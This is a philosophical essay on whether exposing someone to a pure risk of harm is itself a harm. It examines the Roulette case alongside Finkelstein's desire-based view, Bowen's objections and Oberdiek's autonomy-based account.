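# Whether imposing a risk is itself a harm

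## What pure risk is and why it matters whether it harms

People put one another at risk all the time. A driver makes it slightly more likely that a pedestrian will get hurt, and a surgeon does the same to a patient, though usually nobody is hurt. Moral philosophers and lawyers have written at length about the cases where someone is hurt, but they turned to the cases where no one is hurt only later. Placani (2017) observes in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that until fairly recently moral philosophy dealt mostly with acts whose outcomes were settled or knowable. Since then, a debate has developed, largely among philosophers of law, about whether exposing a person to a risk harms that person even if the bad outcome never happens. Stephen Perry has argued since the 1990s that it does not, while Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that it does.

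### The Roulette case

The debate relies on examples, most of which involve a gun. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, uses a case called Roulette. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, comes into the bedroom, points a revolver at her and plays a round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires. Shooter is content with the one round and never plays again.

If Shooter confesses the next morning, Target may well be distressed and fear a repeat, whatever Shooter promises. She might buy a lock, spend her evenings with friends, or move out. Nobody disputes that these are harms or that Shooter is to blame for them. But Bowen sets them aside because they result from Target's finding out, and she might never have found out. If Shooter doesn't confess, Target sleeps through the night and never learns that she had a one in six chance of dying, so she doesn't worry or change anything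 in her life.

A pure risk is one that never leads to the bad outcome and causes no fear or disruption, usually because the person exposed never learns of it. The term goes back to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote of agents who impose a risk of an "unwanted outcome" and never cause one. Oberdiek (2012) points out in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that unwanted outcomes must include fear and disruption as well as injury, because a risk that causes any of these is not pure.

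Pure risk can also arise without a gun. In Rowe's (2021) *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Pure risk can even arise without anyone imposing it. In an example from Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, a woman has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences such stress or discovers the condition, and she lives her whole life as she would have without it. Even if the condition harmed her, no person did, so the case is useful to compare with Roulette, where Shooter behaves so badly that it is hard to focus on the risk rather than on her.

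Outcome harm is the harm a person suffers when the risked event happens, and there is none in Roulette. Risk harm is the harm, if any, of being exposed to a risk, whatever happens afterwards. On the outcome view, exposure harms no one unless something bad results from it. Expected harm, which is distinct from both outcome harm and risk harm, is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-six chance of losing $600 carries an expected harm of $100. But the owner of the money will lose either $600 or nothing, and the dispute is about whether the exposure itself harms him in the meantime.

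### Two accounts of harm

On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the comparison in terms of possible worlds, asking whether the person is better off in the closest world in which the event does not occur. Bowen adopts this account and notes that a tree that falls in the wind can harm a man or his dog, just as a person who drops a tree on them can. Bowen also notes that the account is morally neutral, so a person who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

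To apply the account to Roulette, we compare the actual night with one on which Shooter stayed in her own room. Target wakes at the same hour and in the same health in both cases. Anyone who thinks Shooter harmed Target has to find something that was worse for Target on the actual night.

The other account comes from Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher whose *Harm to Others* (1984) is the source of much of the debate's vocabulary. Feinberg defines harm as a setback to an interest, which means that something in which a person has a stake is made to go worse. He divided interests into two groups. Ulterior interests are a person's larger aims, such as fame or a family. Welfare interests are the things a person needs whatever those aims are, and Placani lists life, health, bodily integrity, emotional stability and a sense of security among them. Rowe notes that Finkelstein, Oberdiek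 and Placani, who all think that risk can harm, use Feinberg's definition. Target kept every interest just mentioned, including her sense of security. Anyone who claims she was harmed on this account must therefore add an interest to the list, or read an existing one more broadly than its name suggests.

The two accounts overlap more than this makes it sound, because a setback needs a baseline: worse than what? Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, works through the options. Feinberg compared a person's condition with what it would have been without the act. Perry prefers a historical comparison, with the person's condition before the act. The two can give different answers:

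- Two separate fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough alone (this happened in a Wisconsin case of 1927). The man who started one of them left the owner worse off than before, but no worse off than the owner would have been without him.
- A kidnapper keeps a model from a pageant in which she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was the day before, by Feinberg's reckoning, but poorer than she would have been.
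- A careless taxi driver breaks a passenger's leg, the passenger misses a flight, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The counterfactual test seems to imply that the driver did the passenger no harm, which is hard to believe.

Some philosophers drop the comparison and count being badly off as harm. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses that view and defends a comparison over time against the more popular counterfactual one. The choice of baseline probably matters less for Roulette than for the taxi. Target was safe before Shooter came in, and she would have been safe had Shooter stayed away. On either comparison, whether she was harmed depends on whether a moment of unnoticed danger counts as being worse off.

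### Harming and wronging

A wrong is a breach of what is owed to someone, whether or not it leaves that person worse off. An attacker whose arm is broken in justified self-defence is harmed but not wronged, so he has no complaint. Harmless trespass is a common example of a wrong without harm. A stranger lets himself into an empty house, sits in the kitchen for an hour and leaves everything as it was. The owner has a complaint, but it is hard to say what the owner has lost. Healey notes that on the philosopher David Owens's view, such a trespass is a wrong only where people have a convention of property.

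Feinberg thought that wrongs without any harm were rare. Suppose someone breaks a promise and the promisee, by luck, ends up better off. Feinberg held that the breach still set back her interest in being able to determine some part of the future for herself. Placani relies on this passage because it makes it easier to argue that Shooter, in wronging Target, also harmed her. But the passage may not apply to Target. The promisee lost some control over plans she was making, whereas Target was asleep, and her only plan that depended on Shooter's gun was the general one of waking up, which the risk did not disrupt.

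### Well-being, standpoint and probability

Any claim that Target is worse off assumes some view of what makes a person well off. Philosophers use the term "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

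Whether a pure risk can count as a harm depends heavily on the theory of well-being. A pure risk by definition makes no difference to how anyone feels, so a consistent hedonist has to say that it harms nobody. A desire theorist can say that it does harm, because a desire can go unfulfilled without the person noticing. An objective list theorist can say so too, if the list includes autonomy or security. Each view on which risk is a harm therefore also faces the objections to the theory of well-being it relies on.

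It also matters whether we judge an act ex ante, by what could be expected before the outcome, or ex post, by what in fact happened. Ex ante, Shooter's act had a one-in-six chance of killing her housemate, but ex post, she pulled the trigger on an empty chamber.

"One in six" can mean several things. A subjective probability is how confident an actual person, such as Shooter, is that the gun will fire. An evidential probability is how confident it would be reasonable to be, given certain evidence. An objective probability depends only on facts outside anyone's mind. Writers on risk often understand it as a relative frequency, so that a woman's risk of a heart attack is 0.1 if ten per cent of the people relevantly like her, her reference class, have one. The three probabilities can differ, for example if the cartridge is a dud and nobody knows it. Philosophers dispute which of them, if any,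 could harm a person.

### What depends on the answer

Nearly everyone agrees that Shooter did something seriously wrong. Bowen argues that it still matters whether she also did harm, because other parts of moral and legal theory already rely on the concept of harm, and gives three examples.

One area where it matters whether pure risk harms is the criminal law. Feinberg held that preventing harm to others counts in favour of a criminal prohibition. John Stuart Mill set a stricter test, on which the state may restrict a person's liberty only where the conduct would harm others. If exposure to risk is a harm, either principle straightforwardly covers Shooter. If it is not, a defender of Mill can still say that a ban on such games prevents, on average, one death in every six rounds. That seems a good reply, though it means punishing Shooter for a round that harmed nobody on the ground that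 other rounds would harm someone.

Rights raise a different difficulty. Many theorists hold that, other things being equal, a right is as stringent, or weighty, as the harm its holder would suffer if others ignored it. This explains why a right against torture is weightier than a right against a slap. Target's right that Shooter not play roulette with her also looks very weighty, but if the round did her no harm, the theory cannot explain why.

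Whether risk is a harm also matters for defensive force. On most theories, a defender may inflict harm only in proportion to the harm averted. Imagine that a third housemate walks in and could stop Shooter only by injuring her. If the chamber is in fact empty and risk is no harm, there is no harm to avert, so Shooter might not be liable to the injury. She would then keep her right against it, and people may usually defend themselves when someone violates their rights. Shooter might therefore be entitled to fight back against Target's rescuer, which can't be correct. The puzzle is hardest ex post, when we know the chamber was empty. The rescuer doesn't know this, and a theory that measures proportion by expected harm would let the rescuer act. But many theories of defence don't measure it that way, and they still face Bowen's problem.

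Rowe adds that the question matters for compensation. Many people believe that the victim of a wrong is owed compensation only if the wrong also did harm. If they are right, and imposing a risk is itself a harm, then many more acts would require compensation. Rowe also mentions person-affecting views in ethics, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. People who hold such a view and think Shooter's act was bad must say that it was bad for Target.

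Bowen claims only that theorising would be easier if risk were a harm. That gives us a reason to look hard for the harm, but it is not evidence that the harm exists.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Bowen distinguishes whether risk is a harm from whether being a harm is what makes it morally significant. "Moral significance" here means roughly what Oberdiek has in mind when asking why subjecting others to risk requires justification at all. Many risky acts are justified, as ordinary driving presumably is, but we still need to explain why they require justification.

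If exposure to risk harms nobody but still matters morally, it must matter for some other reason. Even if exposure does harm some people, that harm may not explain why imposing risk matters. Suppose it harms only people who have a particular kind of desire, or who can direct their own lives. Playing Russian roulette on anyone else would still be monstrous, and the harm of exposure could not be the reason. An account of risk harm has to identify a real loss, and if it is also meant to explain why imposing risk matters, that loss has to be present in every case that matters, including when the person exposed is a baby.

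Explanations that appeal to harm also differ. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) rejects the claim that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being, but accepts that in a narrow range of cases it harms people through its effects, such as distress. This conflicts with Bowen less than it appears to, because Maheshwari calls a risk pure whenever the threatened harm fails to occur, even if the person exposed finds out and is upset. In a case without distress, such as Roulette, only the claim about risk itself remains to be considered.

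Defenders of that claim disagree about what the loss is. Finkelstein holds that people prefer not to be exposed to risks, and that a risk frustrates this preference. Oberdiek thinks the loss is one of autonomy, because a risk, like a hidden trap on a path, takes away a safe option the person would otherwise have had. Seth Lazar, who writes on the ethics of war, appeals to an interest in being secure, which others damage when they make someone depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. Placani holds that someone who aims to injure another person denies the other's equal moral standing and so sets back their interest in dignity. One could also argue that exposure makes a person worse off now, since a life with a one-in-six chance of ending tonight is a worse prospect than the same life without that chance, and people would pay to be rid of it.

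Perry denies that any of this is harm, but allows that imposing a risk may be wrong. Bowen agrees, and suggests that Target had a right that Shooter not bring her so close to being harmed. In *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, Maheshwari (2024) gives a plainer explanation, close to what most people would say. On this view, it is wrong to risk killing someone because it is wrong to kill them, and this remains the reason even when nobody dies.

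## Risk as a frustrated desire

Like almost everyone, Target presumably doesn't want Russian roulette played on her, so Shooter's round went against her wishes. If a person's life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants, then Shooter made Target's life go worse that night, even though she slept through it and felt no different. Finkelstein argued along these lines in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003).

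### Finkelstein's argument

Finkelstein holds that people have "a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks", and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages this interest and lowers the other person's welfare. Rowe, who quotes the passage, also sets out the reasoning behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Other things being equal, people would rather not have a chance of a harm, just as they would rather have a chance of a benefit than not.
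2. Satisfying a person's preference benefits that person, and thwarting it harms them.
3. Imposing a risk of harm on someone thwarts their preference.
4. So imposing a risk of harm on someone harms them.

Finkelstein means objective risk here, understood as a relative frequency. In Rowe's wording of the third step, the risk thwarts a preference to avoid harm. But Target did avoid that harm, since she woke up the next morning. If Shooter thwarted a preference of hers, it was a separate preference not to be in danger.

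Finkelstein does seem to mean a separate preference. *Preferences and Rational Choice* (Adler, Finkelstein and Huang 2003), the introduction to the symposium where the article appeared, describes being at risk as "an intrinsically dispreferable feature of outcomes". It compares two people who both end up unhurt, only one of whom was ever at risk. On Finkelstein's view, the one who was at risk is worse off, and someone who gets a chance of a benefit gains something even if the benefit never comes.

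The introduction points out that this conflicts with the standard economic account of rational choice, on which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she prefers it) by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose Target gives 100 to being alive tomorrow and 0 to being dead. A night with a round of roulette is then worth 5/6 × 100, or about 83, and a quiet night is worth 100, so she has good reason to prefer the quiet night. But if she survives the round, the standard account gives her the full 100, the same as if Shooter had stayed in bed. Finkelstein must hold that surviving the round is worth slightly less than a quiet night, say 99, because having been at risk is a bad part of the outcome.

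Target would prefer quiet nights on either figure, since the revolver might kill her, so that preference doesn't show that the point is missing. Risk aversion doesn't show it either. Adler and colleagues note that, on the standard account, someone may prefer a guaranteed hundred dollars to a ten per cent chance of a thousand. But if that person gambles and wins, the thousand dollars will buy as much as any other thousand. So the first step of Finkelstein's argument, which is hard to deny, gives the third less support than it seems to.

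Bowen calls this the Desire Explanation and restates it using the counterfactual account of harm. Shooter left Target worse off by leaving her desires more frustrated than they would otherwise have been. If the argument works, pure desire theorists must say that Shooter harmed Target, and so must philosophers who think frustrated desires are one of several things that are bad for people. Target has the relevant desire even while asleep, because by an actual desire Bowen means roughly the desire she would have if someone asked her.

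### Actual or informed desires

Perry, Oberdiek and the legal scholar Matthew Adler objected that the argument fails whichever desires we count. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) concluded that imposing a risk, understood as a relative frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

If a risk harms people by frustrating their actual desires, the same risk will harm some people and not others, depending on their tastes. As Perry puts it, "people can prefer or disprefer almost anything", and some may prefer a risky situation to a safe one, the way people who climb without ropes seem to. Oberdiek objects more broadly that people often want what is bad for them, through ignorance or for some other reason, and considers this decisive against measuring anyone's good by their actual desires. In Bowen's illustration, a man wants a slice of cherry pie and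 doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Getting the pie would satisfy his desire, but it is hard to believe that it would be good for him.

The usual remedy is to count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if he knew all the facts (other than facts about what is good or bad). A man who knew about his allergy would probably not want the pie. But once we assume this much knowledge, Oberdiek says, "risk just disappears". Target would know whether the gun was going to fire. If it was, she would be facing death rather than a risk of death, and if it wasn't, she would have nothing to object to.

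Bowen thinks that Finkelstein's argument can survive both objections. Perry is right that, on this view, a risk does no harm to a person who doesn't mind it. But desire theorists already believe that what is good for people depends on their attitudes, and many of them hold the theory for that reason. The pie objection is harder to answer. Bowen suggests that eating the pie is good for the man in one respect, because he wanted it, but bad for him overall, because the reaction frustrates many of his other desires. He seems to have done slightly better than a man who has the same reaction to a slice he never wanted. But Bowen doubts that this reply works in every case. If someone chooses one of two options only because he thinks the other would be painful, and he has them the wrong way round, it is hard to name any desire that he has satisfied.

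Bowen limits what the informed person knows so that risk does not disappear. Suppose the allergy causes a reaction only half the time. The man could know everything about it before he eats, including how often it causes a reaction, and still not know whether it will today. We can therefore ask what he would want given only what he could know ex ante, when there is still a risk for him to dislike. The line between ex ante and ex post knowledge is not clean, because in a deterministic world someone who knew every fact beforehand could work out the outcome. Bowen therefore suggests that we ask what a reasonably informed person would want. Oberdiek had already allowed that an account of "sufficiently informed" preferences might leave some room for risk.

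This repair weakens the reason for appealing to informed desires. Philosophers turned to them because people want the wrong things when they don't know enough, but Bowen's informed person still doesn't know the most important fact, which is whether the risked harm will occur. Imagine that the man with the half-the-time allergy eats the pie, enjoys it and has no reaction. A well-informed version of him would have wanted beforehand to leave it alone, so on the repaired view it was bad for him to eat it. Eating it was certainly imprudent, but it seems odd to say that it made his life go worse, and a critic of risk harm will think the same of Target's case. Finkelstein's defenders probably do better to rely on actual desires, since Target really does want Shooter to leave her alone.

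### Wanting safety for its own sake

Bowen's own objection applies whether we count actual desires or informed ones. A desire is derivative if a person wants something only for the sake of something else, and non-derivative if she wants it for its own sake. In an example from Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only because he wants to ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing. Heathwood thinks the snow did Dan no good, and this seems right.

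Bowen adds a case modelled on one of Derek Parfit's. A woman wants the last apple on a tree. In one version, she can reach it from the ground. In another, she needs a ladder, so she wants one, and finds one nearby. She gets the apple either way. She can't be better off for needing the ladder, but she would be if it were good for people to have their derivative desires satisfied, because she would then get two things she wanted instead of one.

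In both of these examples, a derivative desire is satisfied. In Roulette, the derivative desire is frustrated, but Target still gets what she wanted safety for. Suppose, similarly, that the woman in the apple story wants a ladder and there isn't one, but the wind blows the apple down at her feet. She seems no worse off without the ladder. In the same way, Target wants not to be at risk because she wants not to die. Shooter put her at risk, but she did not die. If she wanted safety only as a means of staying alive, it is hard to see what she lost.

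*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* starts from what it calls the commonsense answer to why people want to be safe, which is that chances matter because of what they are chances of. People care about their chances of getting cancer because they want to avoid cancer, and about the chances of rain because they prefer sunshine.

Bowen thinks it fairly obvious that the desire not to be at risk derives from the desire not to be harmed, and offers another example for anyone who doubts it. In the example, Bloggs is indifferent between not being harmed and being harmed and then fully compensated, including for any anxiety she would feel and any aversion she has to risk. Yet she still wants not to be at risk. Bowen finds this desire very odd, and explains the oddness by saying that people ordinarily want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, which Bloggs doesn't mind as long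 as she is compensated. If people ordinarily wanted to avoid risk for its own sake, her desire would look normal.

The example isn't conclusive. It works best for harms that money can compensate for, and nobody could compensate Target for being dead. Also, an odd desire is still a desire. Adler and colleagues remark that on the economic account there is nothing irrational about spending the day picking blades of grass, and desire theorists are usually just as tolerant. Bowen relied on that tolerance in answering Perry. If Bloggs wants safety for its own sake, a desire theorist should accept that risk harms her, and Bowen is willing to grant that there may be such people. But the example does make it plausible that they are unusual.

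The best evidence on the other side may come from chances of something good. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin, and *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* discusses the intuition that a lottery is the best way to distribute a good that can't be divided. The patient who loses the toss seems to have had something she would have lacked if the doctor had simply picked the other patient. Finkelstein could say that she had a chance, and that the chance was a benefit. But perhaps she only had fair treatment. Suppose instead that a stranger secretly enters her in a prize draw, her number doesn't come up and she never hears about it. Nobody owed her a ticket, so fairness isn't at issue, and it is hard to see how the stranger did her any good. If an unnoticed chance of a prize did her no good, an unnoticed chance of death probably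 did Target no harm.

### Zhou's defence

In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou (2024) accepts that the desire view is widely unpopular and tries to revive it. Zhou claims that exposure to unwanted risks of harm can itself harm people, and renews the case for this in light of recent work. The paper then answers the objection Zhou considers arguably the most formidable, that there is no such thing as risk harm, and ends by replying to critics who think that accepting risk harm would have undesirable consequences.

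The same view appears in Zhou's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), where it rests on a general theory of harm. Like Perry, Zhou favours a historical comparison, on which someone who suffers harm has less well-being than before. A risk is the probability that something will happen. Zhou argues that, on a desire-based account of well-being, people exposed to unwanted risks can then be said to have suffered harm solely because of the exposure. Zhou develops the theory further in *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), arguing that an event harms people by causing them to be worse off, whether or not they would have been better off without it.

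Because only unwanted risks count as harms on Zhou's account, it can accommodate Perry's objection about tastes. Zhou can agree that a climber who likes the danger of a route is not harmed by it. The historical comparison makes no difference in Roulette, but it does in Stefánsson's example if the woman was born with her heart condition. In that case she was never safer than she is now, so on a historical comparison the condition has not harmed her, however much she would have wanted to be without it.

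Bowen's objection depends on why people don't want the risk, which none of this settles. Most people want to avoid a one-in-six chance of being shot because they want to avoid being shot, so the first desire derives from the second. To show that exposure alone harms them, a desire theorist could say that frustrating even a derivative desire is bad for a person. But then the woman under the apple tree is worse off for lacking a ladder she turned out not to need. The harms also multiply too easily. Target wants Shooter to stay out of her room, to leave the revolver in its drawer, not to load it and not to pull the trigger, all because she wants to stay alive. If frustrating each of these desires counts as a harm, Shooter has harmed her four times before we consider the risk itself.

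A desire theorist could instead say that people ordinarily want safety at least partly for its own sake. Finkelstein's view seems to require this, and it is not absurd, since people can want money for what it buys and also simply like having it. But the claim needs support from cases without a wrongdoer, where nobody's behaviour distracts us. Suppose a man learns that twenty years ago a roof tile fell a yard behind him. Setting aside his shudder at the news, would he give up anything now for the tile to have fallen on another day? Some people might, but many would just think they had been lucky.

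Zhou says only that people *can* suffer harm from unwanted risks. Bowen could nearly agree, having allowed that risk may harm those who mind it for its own sake. They disagree mainly about ordinary sleepers. The desire view shows that Shooter harmed them only if derivative desires count or most people want safety for its own sake, and neither seems likely.

### Whether this explains Roulette

Suppose Target does want safety for its own sake. Perhaps she grew up in a war and wants, more than most things, to live where her survival doesn't depend on luck. On a desire theory, Shooter harmed her. But if Shooter had played the same round on a sleeper in the next room who wants to be safe only because she wants to live, Shooter would not have harmed that sleeper. Bowen finds this difference very counterintuitive. A committed desire theorist may be less troubled, since the theory implies that what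 is bad for people depends on what they want.

Some desires that look like desires for safety are really desires to be treated properly by other people. Target might care a great deal, for its own sake, that nobody treats her life as a toy. Shooter frustrated that desire, and would have frustrated it just as much if the cartridge had been a dud and neither of them had known. A dangerous heart condition would not have frustrated it at all. If frustrating this desire harms Target, the harm comes from Shooter's attitude and has little to do with the one-in-six chance.

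Even when the desire is for safety, the harm may be too small to explain what we think about Roulette. On a desire theory, how bad it is to frustrate a desire presumably depends on how strong the desire is. Suppose someone gives 0 to dying, 99 to surviving the round and 100 to a night without the game. Being at risk then loses her one point, a hundredth of what she would lose by dying. For the harm to be serious, she would have to give surviving the round something like 50, and so think an unnoticed near miss half as bad as death. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks this. Yet Target's right that Shooter not play roulette with her seems very weighty even if she doesn't think it.

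The desire view is even weaker as an explanation of why imposing risk matters morally, since Shooter's round would still matter if Target wanted safety only as a means of staying alive. A defender might reply that the desires that count are the ones people would have under ideal conditions, and that everyone would then want safety for its own sake. Bowen answers that this begs the question. If people would have this desire only because they could see that exposing others to risk matters morally, the desire can't explain why it matters.

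Bowen mentions one reason to think the snow was good for Dan after all. It gave him the option of going skiing, and having an option may be valuable even if one never uses it.

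## Risk as a loss of autonomy

If Dan was better off just because he could ski, then people can be worse off for losing an option, even if they would never have used it and never learn that they have lost it. So Shooter may have harmed Target by taking away an option, whether or not she wanted to use it. Oberdiek defended a view of this kind in the article *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), then in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, and later in the book *Imposing Risk* (2017).

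### Raz on having options

Oberdiek takes his idea of autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote the relevant passage from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). To live autonomously, people must use their rational faculties to choose what life to have, they must have adequate options, and they must choose free from coercion and manipulation. Raz adds that the options must be acceptable. A robber who demands a traveller's money or her life leaves her two options, but she could hardly choose death. Bowen calls this requirement Adequate Range and applies it to single choices, so a choice is autonomous only if the person has an adequate range of valuable options.

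Autonomy depends on the range of options people actually have, and they can be wrong about what that range is. Kenneth Simons, a tort scholar who reviewed *Imposing Risk* for the online journal JOTWELL in 2018, illustrates this with a case from John Locke. A man wakes up in a room and stays because he is enjoying a conversation there. Someone has locked the door, but he never tries it. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay".

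The person who locked the door harmed him only if autonomy is part of what makes his life go well. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, assumes that it is, so that people are better off in at least one respect if they lead their lives on their own terms. Wall also mentions that many people value autonomy apart from anyone's interests. They think, for example, that a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of treatment even when the treatment would be better for her. Autonomy of that sort would not support Oberdiek's view, which requires that losing autonomy set back an interest.

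### From traps to risks

In the 2009 article, which Placani quotes at length, Oberdiek imagines that someone fires a gun at you without your noticing. The bullet passes close by your head and leaves you unhurt, but you would have died if you had moved to the left at that moment. Oberdiek concludes that the shot significantly restricted your freedom to move safely, and so diminished your autonomy.

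Oberdiek's 2012 article compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Suppose someone hides a trap on a path, and a walker happens to step around it without noticing. There was still a spot where she could not have stepped safely. In a passage that Bowen quotes, Oberdiek says that the trap takes away the option of stepping there, "or more accurately renders unacceptable the exercise of the option". The correction matters because a risk, unlike a locked door, seldom stops anyone from doing anything. The walker could have stepped on the trap, but she no longer had good reason to want that option. If people laid enough traps around her, she would have no autonomy left.

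Simons suspects that the trap example is persuasive partly because the trapper means to catch somebody. He compares two men. One sets a trap that has a ten per cent chance of catching its intended victim. The other carelessly digs a ditch all the way around someone he hasn't noticed, who then has an eighty per cent chance of falling in. The careless digger restricts his victim's options far more. Oberdiek can agree, because his argument depends on what happens to people's options and not on anyone's intentions. But that makes the ditch a fairer example than the trap.

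Oberdiek claims that pure risk does no material harm but can be "a setback to a nonmaterial autonomy interest of a certain kind", and in that sense a nonmaterial harm. As quoted in Sebok's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), Oberdiek says a risk can affect someone's "normative life" without changing her "experiential or biological life". Oberdiek thinks this is why imposing a risk on someone requires justification, and has a separate test for which risks are permissible.

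According to the abstract of the 2012 article, the interest in autonomy "is implicated whenever one imposes risk of harm on another". But in a note, Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest does not affect the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city, so not every risk does nonmaterial harm. The concession is sensible, but it makes it harder to explain by a loss of autonomy why risking requires justification in general.

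### Which options count

Bowen's case Two Doors is about as favourable to Oberdiek as a case can be. Chooser can go through door A or door B, each of which leads to something valuable. Without her knowledge, Locker locks B. Chooser goes through A. Locker risked harming her, because she might have tried B and failed to get what was behind it. She didn't try B, but Locker still left her only one door she could use. If Adequate Range is correct and autonomy is part of well-being, Locker harmed her.

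But a person can lose an option and still have an adequate range, a point Bowen credits to the philosopher Ben Colburn. A risk that closed one door out of fifty would then do no harm. The best reply, which Bowen suggests on Oberdiek's behalf, is to drop the threshold and say that any loss of options reduces autonomy somewhat. The forest trap would then harm the city dweller very slightly, and so would a stranger who buys the last ticket to a film she never thought of seeing. This isn't absurd, but it makes such harms so common that what matters is how large they are.

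Counting the options a risk removes is the wrong way to judge how serious it is. Simons imagines sitting in a chair while someone fires a gun that will kill him only if he stays perfectly still. The gun removes one option, staying still. If the attacker instead sets up a device that will kill him if he moves at all, it removes every option except staying still. By this count, the device should be much worse for his autonomy, but if he plans to sit there for a while, the gun is obviously the more serious threat.

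Oberdiek could answer that some options matter more than others, and that staying in the chair matters most to someone who intends to stay in it. This seems right. But if we give more weight to options the person is more likely to take, the loss of options is greatest where the risk is most likely to kill, and we could have reached that result by looking at the chance of death alone.

A related difficulty arises from Maheshwari's observation that, other things being equal, the worse it would be to do something to someone, the worse it is to risk doing it. It is surely worse to lay a trap that would kill a walker than one that would take off her leg. But no sensible person would step on either, so both close the same few inches of path. Oberdiek could say that a trap that would only turn her ankle leaves the option partly open, since she might accept that risk if she were in a hurry. But this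 doesn't explain the difference between the two worse traps.

### Risks that remove no option

In a review for JOTWELL, Sebok doubts that every risk involves something like a path with a trap on it, because a wrongdoer may make an unwanted result more likely without reducing the number of choices the victim has.

Simons gives the example of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, but nothing the patient chooses to do will make this more or less likely. Taking the stairs, going abroad and staying in bed are all equally dangerous.

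Oberdiek could reply that the sponge affects every option at once. Before the operation, the patient could go abroad safely. Now the patient can only go abroad with a sponge that might kill, which is a different and worse option. On this description, the surgeon has taken away all of the patient's safe options, and Oberdiek's view seems to apply better here than anywhere. But the options are worse only because the patient might die. Saying that someone has lost the option of travelling without the risk is just another way of saying that the person is at risk, and it doesn't explain why being at risk is a harm.

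Even when a risk makes some choices more dangerous, that may not be what is bad about it. Simons describes another patient, whose surgeon negligently leaves him far more likely to have a sudden fatal heart attack. Hard exercise, smoking and overeating are now more dangerous for him. But if he learned on his deathbed what the surgeon had done, he would more likely mind because he could have died of a heart attack than because running and large dinners had been less safe.

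Placani makes the same complaint about the passing bullet. The victim of an attempted murder might well say that moving left would have killed her, but to her the attack means that someone tried to kill her and might have succeeded, and the lost option of moving left is incidental. Placani agrees with Oberdiek that risks are wrongful when they impinge on autonomy, and doubts only that this captures what is wrong with attacks.

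Oberdiek has a fair answer to this. Simons notes that the book distinguishes between whether an agent is culpable and whether the act is wrongful. The gunman's murderous intention affects how much we should blame him, but it doesn't explain why firing a bullet past someone's head would require justification even if nobody meant any harm. If Oberdiek is right, though, the lost options should look more important when there is no bad intention. They still look incidental in the case of the surgeon and the heart patient, where the surgeon had no such intention.

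### The sleeping victim

It is hard to say which option Target lost. The passing bullet case is a poor comparison, because one position there was deadly and another was safe. Shooter's chamber was empty, so nothing Target did in that second would have got her shot.

Oberdiek can reply that Target lost the option of sleeping safely at home. As Rowe explains, Oberdiek's book assesses a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, and on that evidence lying in that bed was dangerous. Sleeping is barely an activity, but Oberdiek says in a note that how people choose to be is as central to autonomy as what they choose to do.

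Bowen allows that Shooter might have stopped Target's choice to go to sleep from being autonomous, but this may be too generous. Suppose Target went to bed at eleven and Shooter first had the idea at three in the morning. At eleven, as far as anyone could have known, Target's bed was as safe as ever. She made no further choices until she woke up, and by then the danger was over.

Bowen argues that Shooter risked depriving Target of all her later choices, since she would have made none if she had died, but did not deprive her of any. In a second version of Two Doors, each door leads to another choice. Behind A, Chooser will pick between A1 and A2, and behind B, between B1 and B2. Locker locks B, and Chooser goes through A. Her choice between the first two doors was not autonomous, but her choice between A1 and A2 is, because both are open to her. Otherwise, a single choice made without enough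 options would make every later choice non-autonomous too. Target likewise wakes up with as many options as she would have had anyway.

Sebok makes a similar point about someone at dinner who doesn't notice a revolver pointing at them. The trigger clicks on an empty chamber and the diner's options "return to where they were", so it is unclear whether the diner has lost any autonomy.

The obvious reply is that a temporary loss is still a loss. If someone had unlocked the door before Locke's man got up to leave, he would still have spent the evening locked in. This answers Sebok, but it makes the harm very small. Suppose Shooter, instead of playing roulette, had turned the key in Target's bedroom door and turned it straight back. For about a second, Target could not have left her room. Oberdiek would have to count this as a loss of options much like the one in Roulette, and perhaps a clearer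 one, but hardly anyone would think it mattered. Roulette is much worse because Target might have died, and the loss of options doesn't reflect this.

### Infants and the comatose

Some people have no autonomy to lose. Bowen's examples are very young children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. If a villain killed a baby, we would not explain why this was bad for the baby by saying that it narrowed the options the baby was choosing from. So we can't give that explanation when the villain only exposes the baby to a risk of death. Placani imagines someone firing a gun at a person in a coma. The shot restricts neither her movements nor her choices, but it would clearly be wrong to fire.

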